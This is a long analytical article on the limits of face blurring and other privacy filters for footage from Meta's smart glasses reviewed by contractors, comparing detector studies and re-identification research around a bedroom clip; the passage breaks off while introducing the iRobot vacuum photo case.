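Meta names the test sets for Gen 2 on its project page but gives no scores, so it isn't clear whether the new version is better at finding faces that are dark or cut off.

On the page, Meta tells users to choose the EgoBlur generation that matches their device, and says it has measured Gen 2's performance only on Aria data. A camera with a different lens or sensor produces different pictures, and a detector may do worse on them. If Meta uses EgoBlur on Ray-Ban footage, its engineers would need to test it again on that footage rather than rely on the Aria figures.

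### The recording rules behind the test footage

The people who wore Project Aria glasses also differed from Ray-Ban customers. They were research participants who had training and a list of places where they could not record. The rules are on Meta's *Project Aria Glasses* page, which has entries from 2023.

- Participants in Meta's own research could record in Meta's offices, in public places and in their own homes if everyone in the household agreed. Other private venues had to give written consent.
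- They could not record in toilets, changing rooms, prayer rooms or sensitive meetings.
- A white light showed when the glasses were recording. In the UK and Europe, participants recording in public also wore a high-visibility vest and carried flyers about the project.
- If a bystander objected, the participant had to stop or delete the recording. Engel, Somasundaram and colleagues (2023), in *Project Aria*, describe a switch on the glasses that does both at once.
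- Recordings normally spent 72 hours in quarantine on Meta's servers, during which the participant could delete them before any researcher used them.

Software blurred the faces and license plates in public recordings only after all this, but before researchers could see the footage. Meta did not make the same promise on this page for recordings in private homes, where it relied on the household's consent.

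In Project Aria, blurring was the last of several safeguards. When EgoBlur missed a face, it probably belonged to someone in a street or an office, near a person whose glasses were visibly recording. The rules should have kept people on the toilet or in a changing room out of the footage. Ray-Ban customers don't have to be trained before they use the glasses, and they can wear them into a bathroom. Aria participants also had three days to change their minds, whereas a Ray-Ban wearer who sets off the assistant by accident may never learn that the picture exists.

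If participants followed the rules, the Aria test footage would contain few of the scenes that the Nairobi annotators found most disturbing. EgoBlur's 93.8% recall on that footage is weak evidence of how it would perform on footage of someone undressing beside a bedside lamp, where it is unlikely to do better.

### Fewer missed faces, more false alarms

Buettner and colleagues tested EgoBlur at two threshold settings, which the Aria figures do not compare. They used their own street footage, recorded from a car and from a small vehicle in a bicycle lane. They labelled 349 faces and 610 plates by hand in 300 frames, and counted a face or plate as protected if the blur covered at least 80% of the box drawn around it.

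| Threshold | Faces protected, of 349 | False alarms for faces | Plates protected, of 610 | False alarms for plates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 149 (43%) | 3 | 248 (41%) | 5 |
| 0.5 | 209 (60%) | 148 | 389 (64%) | 36 |

Lowering the threshold protected another 60 faces but added 145 false alarms, or about 2.4 for each extra face. The tradeoff was much better for license plates, with 141 more protected and 31 more false alarms.

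These recall figures are very poor, but they don't estimate how well EgoBlur works on footage from glasses. Many faces in street footage are small, far away or behind a windscreen, and Buettner and colleagues labelled every one that showed eyes, a nose or a mouth. They also tuned their own competing software on this footage, but not EgoBlur. *CoopScenes* (2024), a paper on another road dataset, also had its own rival tool. In its test, EgoBlur found 63% of faces and 71% of plates when unnecessary blurring was held to 0.02%. Both results make it hard to treat the 99.2% recall for plates in Meta's car parks as typical of the software.

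Setting EgoBlur's threshold very low can hide details that annotators need, even though each false alarm blurs only a few pixels. At the lower setting, EgoBlur produced about one false alarm for every two frames. If one falls on the leaf that the wearer asked about, the annotator can no longer tell whether it is basil or mint. The reasoning of Buettner and colleagues would still favor a very low threshold, because they rank tools by how much they protect privacy and treat false alarms as a minor drawback.

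Even a correct blur can make annotation harder, for example by hiding which way a pedestrian is looking. For *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), a collection of Indian traffic images, the organisers gave annotators the original frames so that they could label small objects accurately, and blurred faces and number plates only in the published version. Showing annotators unblurred footage may be tolerable when it comes from a traffic camera, but would be a poor solution for footage filmed in bedrooms.

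Meta faces the same trade-off between missed faces and unnecessary blurs with any detector, whether or not it uses EgoBlur. In Buettner and colleagues' test, the lower threshold is the better choice if exposing one face is worse than about 2.4 unnecessary blurs, which seems obviously true for intimate footage. But an unnecessary blur can spoil a label for Meta, while a missed face harms the person in the picture, who will probably never find out about it. Meta therefore has a reason to set the threshold higher than the people in the footage would want. It has not said what threshold it chose for Ray-Ban footage.

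### Second checks after EgoBlur

Research teams that use EgoBlur often don't rely on it alone. For *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a set of first-person recordings for testing AI memory, researchers blurred faces automatically, then checked the results by hand for any the software had missed. Meta took even more care with the *Aria Everyday Activities Dataset* (2024), which it recorded indoors with everyone's consent. Its staff marked and blurred every face by hand and left out any recording with frames that failed a quality check.

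Meta was preparing that dataset for publication, which justifies more care than showing footage only to contractors. Manual checking also suits published data better, because the checker has to look at the faces the software missed, which the filter on Ray-Ban footage is supposed to prevent. Still, showing those faces to a small team of checkers would be better than showing them to a large workforce of annotators.

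Software can do some of this checking too. *EgoEMS* (2025), a collection of first-person videos of emergency medical work, used a second detector, Grounding DINO, out of concern that EgoBlur could miss faces that were side-on or partly hidden. EgoBlur also blurs each frame separately, so it can lose a face it found a moment earlier. Grounding DINO's boxes were therefore passed to SAM 2, a model that outlines an object and follows it through a video. People still checked every video by hand afterwards. SAM 2 is a Meta model, so the company could have added a similar second pass to its Ray-Ban filter without showing the footage to anyone.

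## Two first-person video datasets that measured missed faces

Two research teams outside Meta used software to hide faces in footage from head-worn cameras and published how many faces it missed. Neither team used Ray-Ban footage, so their figures do not measure Meta's filter, but they show how widely the miss rate can vary with the camera, the light and the method of counting.

### Faces filmed from workers' hats

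In November 2026, researchers at Grounded Superintelligence and BitRobot described RoboCap-10k, a dataset of 10,000 hours of video for training robots. Bakers, garment workers, mechanics and others in 11 countries filmed it during their paid shifts, each wearing a hat with six cameras. The cameras also recorded customers, co-workers, passers-by and sometimes the wearer's own face in a mirror. Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026) explain in *RoboCap-10k* how they found and blurred these faces.

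They trained their own detector on about 1,000 hours of footage from the hats, in which people had marked the faces. They then compared it with RetinaFace, the widely used detector whose boxes Meta had used to train EgoBlur. The test used 1,336 faces from recording sessions they had left out of the training.

To make the comparison fair, the team adjusted the thresholds until both detectors made false alarms at the same rate, first one in every 5 frames and then one in every 20. The table shows the share of faces that each detector found.

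| Faces in the RoboCap test | RoboCap detector, 0.2 false alarms per frame | RoboCap detector, 0.05 | RetinaFace, 0.2 | RetinaFace, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.7% | 77.3% | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| Small (24 to 32 pixels) | 69.8% | 51.1% | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| In the outer quarter of the image | 85.1% | 71.2% | 18.1% | 15.8% |
| Filmed by the "eye" cameras, one of the hat's two fisheye pairs | 88.8% | 78.9% | 2.5% | 1.7% |

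At 0.2 false alarms per frame, the team's detector would leave 123 of every 1,000 faces visible, and RetinaFace would leave 702.

For these figures, Hughes and colleagues counted a face as found if the detector's box and the human-drawn box had an overlap of at least 0.3, a more lenient threshold than the 0.5 used in the EgoBlur test. At 0.3, a box that lies wholly inside the face can count while covering only 30% of it. When they required 0.5, the recall of their own detector fell from 87.7% to 82.0%, so for about 76 of the 1,336 faces, its box was in roughly the right place but fitted badly.

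The team released the dataset at a setting of 0.05 false alarms per frame, where their detector misses 227 faces in 1,000. They chose it because a needless blur in this footage often covers the wearer's hands or the object they are handling, which a robot has to learn from. At 30 frames a second, even 0.2 false alarms per frame would mean six needless blurs every second. The precision figures imply that the test had about 1,700 frames, and that the 0.2 setting found some 140 more faces but raised about 260 more false alarms. The team thought that was too many, though it is fewer than two false alarms for each extra face. Their choice would be harder to defend for footage of bedrooms than it is for footage of bread and motorcycles.

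With 1,336 faces, chance alone could shift the 87.7% by about two points either way, and by more if the same person appears many times. This is far too little to explain the gap between the two detectors. The comparison favours the team's detector, which was trained on footage from the same model of hat, while RetinaFace was not. The gap is therefore better evidence of how much a detector gains from training on footage similar to what it will filter than of the quality of RetinaFace's design.

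### Why head-worn cameras make faces hard to find

Hughes and colleagues blame much of the problem on ordinary detectors learning from photographs taken at eye level. A camera on a hat films many faces from above, so the hair and forehead fill much of the view and the eyes and mouth look squashed together.

Four of the hat's six cameras have fisheye lenses, which also make faces harder to detect. These lenses capture 180 degrees from side to side by bending the scene increasingly towards the edge of the image, so faces there look stretched or curved. RetinaFace's recall fell from 29.8% overall to 18.1% in the outer quarter of the image, while the detector trained on such images lost less than three points.

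Hands and tools hide parts of faces, and a quick turn of the wearer's head blurs the whole picture, even if everyone else is standing still. Faraway faces are also harder to detect because they cover few pixels. *The Impact of Image Resolution on Face Detection* (2025) reports that a recent detector, YOLOv11, found 59% of faces in the paper's main comparison but only 21% when the images were 160 pixels in size.

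However, not every small face exposes someone. Buettner and colleagues cite research in which people could only guess at unfamiliar faces once the eyes were about 10 pixels apart. By their measurements, such a face is about 25 pixels wide, close to the smallest in the RoboCap test. They warn that friends or a recognition program might still recognize a face that small.

RetinaFace's 2.5% with the eye cameras is the oddest result. Hughes and colleagues do not explain it, but they mention that faces appear in the footage at various orientations. Perhaps these cameras record many faces tilted or upside down.

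Ray-Ban glasses would share some of these problems. Wearers turn their heads and hold objects up to the camera, and a pair left on a bedside table films the room from a low and possibly tilted position. When the glasses are worn, though, the camera sits at eye level, so it films a standing person from much the same angle as a photographer would.

### The Visual Experience Dataset and its two samples

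RetinaFace did far better on *The Visual Experience Dataset* (Greene, Balas and colleagues, 2024), which contains more than 240 hours of first-person video gathered for research on human vision. Participants recorded 717 sessions between 2020 and 2023 with head-mounted cameras while they cooked, walked, skateboarded or played music. They chose what to film, and could pause the recording with a remote button or delete any part afterwards.

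The team's software halved the size of each frame to save time, ran RetinaFace on it, and blurred an ellipse around each face it found. Greene and colleagues describe no tracking between frames. They chose RetinaFace because it performed best of several leading detectors, most of which did worse on children and people who were not white.

They then measured its sensitivity, or recall, at above 87% on the most challenging material and above 99% on 150 "typical face frames".

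It is unclear what the 87% refers to. Greene and colleagues write that they audited about 3,000 of the most challenging sessions, but they recorded only 968 sessions and included 717 in the dataset. The journal version, *The visual experience dataset*, has the same wording. They probably meant 3,000 frames, or perhaps 3,000 faces. If so, the result is fairly reassuring, because it comes from a small and deliberately difficult part of a collection of more than 20 million frames. But they do not explain how they chose the challenging material.

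The 99% figure comes from only 150 frames. If each contained one face, a sensitivity above 99% means that RetinaFace missed at most one. A detector that misses 2% of faces would do this well by luck about one time in five, so the audit is too small to reliably distinguish a detector that misses one face in 200 from one that misses one in 50.

Recall over the whole dataset depends on how common the difficult faces are. If one face in ten were difficult, and RetinaFace found 87% of those and 99% of the rest, it would miss 22 of every 1,000 faces, including 13 difficult ones.

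### How one detector can score 30% and 99%

Much of the difference between the two datasets comes from the cameras. Most Visual Experience sessions used a 101-degree lens, and the rest used a 125-degree lens with heavy fisheye distortion. Both are much narrower than RoboCap's 180 degrees. Many Visual Experience participants were also researchers or people close to them, filming during the pandemic, so the faces in their videos were probably nearer to the camera than those of customers and passers-by in a workplace.

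RoboCap's overall figure for RetinaFace includes footage from the eye cameras, in which RetinaFace found almost no faces. Hughes and colleagues do not say what share of the faces came from these cameras. If half did, RetinaFace would have found about 57% of the faces from the other cameras.

The two tests may also have used different detection thresholds. Greene and colleagues don't report how often RetinaFace raised false alarms, so they could have run it at a setting that blurred many patches with no face in them. The RoboCap test required a low false-alarm rate.

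Buettner and colleagues' tests show how much the method of counting can matter. They ran deface, a free face-blurring tool, on their own street recordings and on PP4AV, a public collection of driving footage. When they counted any face whose box overlapped the blur by at least 0.3, as in the RoboCap test, the tool found 97.1% of faces in their recordings and 84.8% in PP4AV. When they required the blur to cover 80% of the box, the scores fell to 96.6% for their recordings and 15.9% for PP4AV.

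The boxes in PP4AV enclose the whole head, so a blur that hides the eyes, nose and mouth can still be scored as a failure if it leaves out too much hair. Buettner and colleagues had enlarged every tool's blurred areas to allow for this. The change of footage accounts for about 12 points of the difference between the two collections, and the stricter rule accounts for nearly all the rest.

A company could therefore truthfully say that the same detector finds 30% of faces or 99%. If Meta published a single recall figure for its Ray-Ban filter, it would mean little unless Meta also described the test footage and explained what counted as finding a face.

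The Visual Experience Dataset is probably a better guide to Ray-Ban footage than RoboCap-10k, because it includes ordinary life at home and most of its sessions used a less extreme lens. RoboCap-10k largely omits household and personal activities. But the Visual Experience participants knew when they were recording, while the Nairobi annotators suspected that many people in the clips they saw did not.

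Greene and colleagues also found that faces appeared a median of 13 degrees above the middle of the picture. A wearer who looks down to ask about a plant could easily cut off the face of someone standing behind it, and EgoBlur missed cut-off faces most often.

### What low light does to detectors

A former Meta employee said that the algorithms sometimes miss faces, especially in difficult lighting. Neither audit reports its results by lighting condition, and Hughes and colleagues say that poor lighting is under-represented in their dataset. Other recent experiments test more directly whether difficult lighting leads to missed faces.

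*AegisBench* (2026) tested software that looks for missing people in aerial photographs. To isolate the effect of light, it ran three detectors on the same photographs, darkened by computer to several degrees. At the third level of darkening, none of the detectors found any of the 1,434 people. Because artificial darkness may differ from real darkness, it also ran one of the detectors on 300 real images taken at dusk or night, where it found 2 of 759 people. The experiment shows that darkness alone can make a detector fail, but not how often this happens indoors, since it used whole people seen from the air rather than faces across a bedroom.

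Researchers often test face detectors on DARK FACE, a collection of about 10,000 images of real dark scenes. They usually report mean average precision, which combines recall and precision across all thresholds. Higher is better, but a score of 10% does not mean that the detector found 10% of the faces. *Boosting Object Detection with Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation* (2023) lists a score of 8.6% for RetinaFace after training on ordinary photographs. The best ordinary detectors in the same list scored 16.1%, and one of them, DSFD, reached 46.0% after further training on dark images.

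The same paper suggests what goes wrong inside the detector when a picture is dark. A neural network turns a picture into many signals, each of which responds to a particular visual pattern. Some of these signals were much weaker for dark pictures than for well-lit ones, which leaves the later parts of the network with less information for deciding whether a patch of the picture is a face.

Brightening the picture first improves detection, but scores stay low. In *From Enhancement to Understanding* (2025), brightening raised DSFD's score from 16.1% to 29.4% and that of another detector, YOLOv3, from 10.8% to 16.9%. *Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) reports that some brightening methods wash out parts of the image and can make faces harder to locate.

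Training detectors on images of faces in the dark helps more, but they still miss many faces. *FRBNet* (2025) compares a dozen methods for improving detection in the dark, using two detectors trained on images from DARK FACE. The highest recall was 83.1%, which would leave 169 of every 1,000 faces visible.

These results support the former employee's explanation, but detection probably drops less in an ordinary home, because a room with a lamp on is brighter than most of the scenes in DARK FACE. The drop there may be closer to EgoBlur's, from 94% to 85%, in dark colour footage from research glasses.

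Dim rooms can also worsen motion blur. Greene and colleagues let their camera collect light for longer in dim places, and a face that moves during that time leaves a smear. Dim rooms may also affect some people more than others. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), which tested commercial and academic detectors, found more errors in dimly lit photos and in photos of older and darker-skinned people.

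But poor light explains only some of the missed faces. RetinaFace missed 70% of the faces in the RoboCap test, and most of that footage comes from workplaces that were presumably bright enough for people to sew, cook or solder. If Meta's engineers fixed only the lighting problem, the filter could still miss faces that were tilted, distant or partly hidden.

### Why misses come in runs, and what tracking can fix

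If misses were independent from frame to frame, a detector with 99% recall would keep one person's face covered throughout only about 5% of ten-second clips. Raising that share to 95% would require 99.98% recall. At 87.7% recall, the figure for RoboCap's own detector, the face would stay covered for a full third of a second only 27% of the time.

Real misses come in runs because successive frames look almost the same. A set of 100 ten-second clips, each showing one person, contains 30,000 frames at 30 frames per second. At 99% recall, the detector misses the face in 300 of those frames. If the misses are scattered at random, about 95 of the clips have at least one uncovered frame, typically two or three. If the misses come in one-second runs, there are ten runs, so at least 90 of the clips stay fully covered. In the remaining clips, an annotator sees the face for a full second without pausing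 the video.

Tracking software can fill some of these gaps by linking the boxes around the same face in successive frames, then extending them to earlier and later frames where the detector found nothing. Hughes and colleagues did this for RoboCap-10k. They also enlarged each box by 15% before blurring, in case it was slightly out of place, but kept the enlargement small so that the blur would not spread to nearby hands.

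Tracking works very well on scattered misses. If a tracker could fill any gap of up to five frames and misses were independent, fewer than one clip in 1,000 would have an uncovered frame, even at 87.7% recall. The same tracker would still leave most of every one-second run of misses uncovered. It could try to fill longer gaps, but the longer a face goes undetected, the harder it is to guess where it has moved.

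*Personal Privacy Protection via Irrelevant Faces Tracking and Pixelation* (2021) addresses missed detections in live video, which made the mosaic over a face blink on and off. When a face is missed for only a few frames, the software estimates its position in those frames. For longer gaps, it runs a second network that marks anything that might be a face, then uses a statistical test to discard the false alarms.

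Adding tracking can also lower the software's measured performance, as it did in *Robust Human Identity Anonymization using Pose Estimation* (2023). This may be because a tracker that loses its target can move the blur box to the wrong place and leave the face uncovered. The released RoboCap videos probably have fewer uncovered faces than the detector's 77.3% recall suggests, but Hughes and colleagues do not report recall after tracking, so nobody outside the team can tell how many fewer.

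If the detector never finds a face in a clip, there is nothing to track, but software can look for the person's body and work out where the head must be. Buettner and colleagues' tool does this alongside ordinary face detection. It protected 97.1% of the faces in their street recordings, compared with 92.3% without the body step. The tool takes about three seconds per frame, so a ten-second clip would take 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. It might also fail in a very dark room, since the detectors in *AegisBench* looked for whole people and found almost none at night.

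## A bedroom clip that face blurring cannot make private

One Nairobi annotator described a video in which a man puts his glasses on a bedside table and leaves the room. "Shortly afterwards his wife comes in and changes her clothes," the annotator said, according to Futurism's *Reality Check*. Fortune (2026) notes that the wife had never agreed to the recording.

Face detectors miss some faces. But even if Meta's filter had blurred the woman's face beyond recovery in every frame, the annotator would still have watched her undress in her bedroom, and might have learned a good deal about who she was.

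### What perfect blurring would leave

Blurring her face would leave her body in view, along with her hair, her build, the way she moves, any scar or tattoo, and the room. A neighbour would immediately recognise a church tower outside the window, though most strangers would not.

If she spoke, perhaps on the phone, an annotator with access to the sound would hear what she said, even if Meta had changed the pitch of her voice. A letter, a pill bottle or a bank card could easily be lying next to the glasses.

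The annotator called the woman the man's wife. Presumably nobody at Meta had told the annotator this, so something in the clip suggested it. If the clip came from a Live AI session, the bedroom was probably in the US or Canada, the countries where UploadVR says Live AI was available.

The wearer's account could also help identify the people in a clip. Meta must be able to link voice recordings to an account, because the app lists the recordings for the wearer. An annotator doesn't need that link to label a clip and may never have seen it. But if several clips from one wearer carried the same code, an annotator could use a name on a parcel in one clip to identify the couple in another.

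A filter would have to do three separate jobs on this clip, and a tool that does one perfectly can still be useless for the other two. To hide the woman's identity, it would have to cover her whole body, not just her face. To remove private text, it would have to find objects such as cards and letters, then read them to decide what to cover. To keep annotators from seeing the undressing, it would need a classifier that recognises it and withholds the clip.

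### Recognising people without their faces

Researchers have long known that software can recognise people by more than their faces. *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2015) describes a system that also used the body, attributes such as age and gender, and the surrounding scene. For example, it could recognise a surfer whom it had missed when using only the head and body.

Software can identify people from their outline or movement even when their faces are hidden. *MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) describes a privacy system for smart glasses that covers people's whole bodies, and reports two experiments on this problem. In the first, software tried to match plain silhouettes from 103 clips of 20 people to known people. Its first choice was right 38% to 44% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 11% by chance. In the second, 5,375 recordings of 50 people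 walking were reduced to moving skeletons. A neural network trained on these skeletons identified the walker 90% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

These figures probably overstate the risk in the bedroom clip. The software had only 20 or 50 people to choose from, and a woman crossing a bedroom takes just a few steps. Changing clothes also alters her outline. But the clip shows her skin, hair and clothing, which the silhouettes did not. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) reports that blurring faces only marginally reduced the accuracy of software that matches whole bodies across surveillance images.

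The husband is harder to identify because he is behind the camera for most of the time he is present. But Hoshen and Peleg (2014), in *An Egocentric Look at Video Photographer Identity*, showed that footage from a head-worn camera can reveal who is wearing it. They recorded 32 people with two different cameras. Their software tracked how each wearer's head bobbed and swayed by dividing each frame into 50 blocks and measuring how far the picture in each block shifted from one frame to the next. From 12 seconds of video, a neural network picked the right wearer 90% of the time, when chance was 3%. Twenty of the people came back a week later, many in different shoes, and the network recognised 91% of their clips. A simple form of image stabilisation lowered the same-day figure only to 86%.

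The method relies on body motion from walking, so it could use only the footage from before the man took off his glasses and put them on the table.

*EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this work from the camera's movement to everything in the picture. The benchmark contains 5,625 first-person clips recorded in 131 places and another 4,000 that 112 people filmed at home. In one test, a model received a clip and had to find another by the same wearer. The best model's first choice was right 81% of the time, compared with 0.57% by chance. On the home videos, which it had not trained on, it was right 72% of the time. When the model had to find the wearer in footage that someone else had filmed, its first choice was right 50% of the time.

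The best model also found a clip from the same place 89% of the time. This result matters more for a pair of glasses on a table, because a bedroom stays much the same from day to day. Recognising the place may explain part of the result for the home videos, since a model that recognises someone's kitchen has in effect recognised the person.

These results depend on special training. Without it, the models matched identity less than 8% of the time and the scene at most 29% of the time. These figures contradict Li and colleagues' abstract, which says that even models without special training recover identity and scene with 70% to 80% accuracy. The models did better at guessing the wearer's gender, with 73% accuracy, though always guessing the more common gender would have given 61%.

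All these methods also need other footage for comparison. The software can match two clips of the same woman or the same bedroom, but it can name her only if one of the clips already has her name attached. An annotator without a phone has nothing to compare the clip with, but someone who obtained a leaked copy could compare it with family videos on social media. *Who Is Ego?* (2026), a paper on finding the wearer of a camera in footage from other cameras, warns that this technique could single out journalists, protesters and witnesses who film.

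### Finding cards, letters and pill bottles

Photographs by blind people are a good test for software that detects private objects because blind photographers, like glasses left on a bedside table, often capture things by accident, off-centre or partly out of frame. *BIV-Priv-Seg* (Tseng, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study of more than 40,000 images from an app that answers blind people's visual questions. Over 10% of those images revealed something private.

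Tseng and colleagues ran their own tests on 1,028 photographs taken by 26 blind or low-vision people. The photographers received props, such as fake bank cards and medical bills, so that nobody's real details were at risk. People outlined the 16 types of object in the pictures by hand. Tseng and colleagues then tried several models that can locate an object from a written description.

The best combination, Grounding DINO with the outlining model SAM, had a recall of 70% when the instruction named the object, such as "bank statement". With the general instruction "private object", recall fell to 31%. The software could find many of the objects but was poor at identifying which ones were private. Even when given the object's name, it found only 51% of the smallest third of objects, compared with 87% of the largest. A card across the room from the glasses would be among the small ones.

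False alarms were a serious problem too. Nearly one picture in five contained none of the objects, usually because the photographer had missed the target or a document lay face down. Grounding DINO with SAM still marked something in every one of them. A filter that behaved like this would cover something in every clip, even those with nothing to hide.

Software that finds a letter can cover all of it or only part. *Beyond Blanket Masking* (Murrugarra-LLerena, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that covers only the riskiest text. It finds the object, turns it upright, reads the text and sorts each piece into a category such as "name" or "card number". It then blacks out the high-risk categories in the original picture. Two people rated each of 168 masked pictures from 1 (no protection) to 5 (perfect protection). Covering the whole object averaged 4.2, and covering only high-risk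 text averaged 3.9.

That difference is small, but the failures are worrying. The system missed a name on a credit card that was partly out of frame, and another in the body of a letter. Some pictures were too blurred for the software to interpret, but a person could still read the text in them. A filter that has to read text before hiding it leaves such text exposed, so covering the whole object would be safer.

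Selective masking, which covers only high-risk text, kept 26% more of the picture than covering whole objects did. One model, Qwen2.5-VL, recognised the private object in 81% of the original pictures, 65% of those with selective masking and 15% of those with the whole object covered. Models also judged 11% more of blind people's questions answerable with selective masking. However, Murrugarra-LLerena and colleagues had chosen questions that can be answered without high-risk text, such as what type of form this is. If a wearer asks who a letter is from, selective masking removes the name that would answer the question.

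Murrugarra-LLerena and colleagues also had to define "high-risk", and they based it on the financial losses reported in 5,906 news stories about identity theft. By that measure, a pregnancy test box needs no masking, though many people would rather show a stranger their address than that box. The team acknowledges that its scores leave out embarrassment and anxiety.

People also disagree about what is private. In *EgoVeil*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked ten people to record their daily lives with Ray-Ban Meta glasses, then mark anything in the footage they wanted hidden. Some marked the address labels on parcels, while others didn't mind them. One person marked their own shaking legs because they considered the shaking a bad habit. Several noticed private details only on a second look.

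Wang and Zhang therefore built software that learns each wearer's preferences. One model describes every part of the picture, and another compares each description with the wearer's past choices to decide whether to hide that part, leave it visible or ask the wearer. The software hid 84% of what the wearers wanted hidden. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates at hiding private parts and leaving the rest alone, was 92%, so it must have left about 99% of the rest untouched. In a separate comparison, balanced accuracy was 57% without any past choices, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and 96% with the wearer's full history.

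This is probably the most relevant of these experiments, because the footage came from the same product. But the study was small, and its participants knew that a researcher would sit with them while they reviewed their recordings, so they probably didn't film much undressing. The software also learns what the wearer wants hidden, so in the bedroom clip it would have followed the husband's preferences about his wife's body rather than hers.

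### Why a nudity classifier might miss someone undressing

A nudity classifier gives each picture a score, and a company withholds pictures that score above some threshold. Published tests mostly use art or large collections of web images, so they show typical errors but not how often a classifier would fail on footage from glasses.

*Large image datasets* (2020) used a classifier to search for pornographic and voyeuristic pictures in ImageNet, a collection used to train image-recognition models. The classifier scored more than a million images from 0 to 1. Pictures in the bikini category averaged 0.859, partly because the score included the classifier's "sexy" category as well as pornography. A company that withheld every picture with such a score would lose many ordinary beach pictures, but the bikini category also contained 24 pictures that people confirmed as voyeuristic. Exposed genitals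 also appeared in the kimono category, where a reviewer would be unlikely to look for them.

*Multimodal datasets* (2021) examined LAION-400M, a much larger collection of web images. The dataset's creators had used a model to label each image as unlikely to be explicit, unsure or explicit, but the paper concluded that these labels were unreliable for filtering.

*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) compared three classifiers on artworks, counting every artistic nude as safe. One raised far fewer false alarms than the others, but it was more permissive towards nudity in general and no better at telling art from pornography. If Meta chose a classifier for its low number of false alarms, it could likewise end up with one that let more footage of naked people through.

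These classifiers are several years old, and newer models are probably better. A more basic problem is that they detect nudity, and a private scene may show little of it. The woman in the clip was changing her clothes and may have been in her underwear for most of it, and a person on the toilet can be almost fully dressed. A model that describes scenes in words, like the first stage of Wang and Zhang's software, seems a better starting point because it could detect "a person getting changed" instead of a certain amount of skin.

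### What blurring protects, and what heavier masking costs

Blurring her face would still have given the woman some protection. A face is usually the easiest way to identify someone in a picture, and an annotator in Nairobi was very unlikely to know her. Blurring would also defeat an ordinary face search if the clip leaked.

*Pixelation is NOT Done in Videos Yet* (Zhou, Pun and Wang, 2019) mentions an online experiment with 47 people and concludes that blurring can help when the viewer is a stranger but gives no protection when the viewer knows the person. It also mentions experiments in which people recognised some famous faces despite blurring, more often in moving clips than in still ones. The paper is weak evidence, since it gives no results for any of these experiments and may be describing other researchers' work. Its conclusion is still plausible, because a friend could recognise the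 person's hair, voice or bedroom.

But a stranger watched the woman undress, which wronged her whether or not she could be identified. Hiding her face or other identifying details would not have prevented that unless her body was hidden too.

Umair and colleagues' system hides the body by replacing each person with a plain grey rectangle. On silhouettes, this reduced a trained neural network's accuracy from 38% to 11%, which is no better than chance, and a simpler matching method's accuracy from 44% to 17%. They also tried DeepPrivacy2, which repaints a person with a synthetic body. It left the outline almost unchanged, so the two methods' accuracy fell only to 37% and 43%.

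The rectangles covered 98.5% of the pixels belonging to people in the test footage. Coverage fell to 88% when the wearer's head moved quickly, a problem that glasses on a table would not have. The detector found 97.6% of the people it was meant to find, about the same as EgoBlur's recall for faces in the same footage. The detector's recall fell to 87.4% for everyone in view, including small figures in the background.

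The drawback is that annotators can't label anything hidden from them. The table shows what each approach would do to the bedroom clip if it worked perfectly.

| Filter | Could someone recognise her? | Would the annotator see her undress? | What could the annotator still label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur her face | Yes, from her body, voice or room | Yes | Almost everything |
| Cover text on cards and letters | Yes | Yes | Everything except the covered text |
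| Cover her with a grey rectangle | Perhaps, from her voice, her room or papers | No | The room and the objects in it |
| Withhold the clip | No | No | Nothing in this clip |

Meta could cover people with grey rectangles in footage used to teach the assistant about objects such as lamps. But a rectangle would ruin a clip in which the wearer had asked whether a jacket matched their trousers, or what someone across the street was doing. If Meta covered everyone in all its footage, its annotators could hardly check any answers about people.

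### Whether withholding clips avoids the conflict

Meta would lose almost nothing by withholding the bedroom clip. The wearer had left, so there was probably no question for the assistant to answer, and other clips show beds and wardrobes just as well. Unlike masking, withholding a clip does not damage the pictures that annotators still work on.

False alarms are the drawback, but they do less harm than missed intimate clips. As an invented example, suppose that 500 of 100,000 clips show something intimate. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would let 50 intimate clips through and withhold 1,990 harmless ones. With a lower threshold, it might catch 98% and wrongly flag 10%, which would let only 10 intimate clips through but withhold 9,950 harmless ones. That is about 200 extra harmless clips withheld for each additional intimate clip kept from annotators.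 Meta would still have about 90,000 clips, and its customers produce more every day.

If the classifier reacts to bare skin, though, it will filter out a disproportionate number of clips from beaches, swimming pools and nurseries, and the assistant may get worse at answering questions there. Meta could partly correct this by collecting more pictures of those places from volunteers.

The conflict returns when the wearer is asking about the private thing itself. A blind person may want to know the result of a pregnancy test or whether a rash has spread. If a filter withholds all of these pictures, annotators can't check the answers. Tseng and colleagues' photographs suggest that Meta could instead pay people to photograph fake cards, letters and test results, and have annotators learn the difficult cases from those. Props work less well for rashes, but volunteers could agree to share pictures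 of real ones.

A classifier will also miss some intimate clips. The bedroom clip presumably began with an ordinary view of a room, so a classifier that checked only the opening frames would have passed it. It would have to check frames throughout the video and withhold the whole clip if it flagged any of them.

Meta may have been able to withhold this clip without recognising undressing. Hoshen and Peleg's work relies on the constant small movements of a camera on someone's head, and those movements stop when the glasses are on a table. Software could detect this and withhold whatever the camera recorded afterwards, even in a room too dark for a face detector. It would also withhold some harmless footage of empty rooms, but that footage is of little use to annotators. The rule would have stopped the annotator from seeing this woman undress, though it would do nothing about a wearer who walks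 into the bathroom with the glasses on.

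## Earlier cases of staff and contractors seeing home recordings

Years before the Swedish investigation, people working to improve other household products had seen or heard private moments in strangers' homes. Three well-documented cases involve photos from iRobot's test vacuum cleaners, accidental recordings by Apple's Siri, and videos from Ring's home cameras. The cases differ in whether the recording was intentional, what the company filtered out before people reviewed it, who had access to it, and what the company changed afterwards.

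### Photos from iRobot's test vacuums

iRobot makes the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Some models have a camera that helps them avoid obstacles such as shoes. To train the software for its J7 series, iRobot placed development versions in the homes of employees and recruited testers. It sent more than two million of the resulting images to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that hires people in poorer countries to label data, according to HotHardware.

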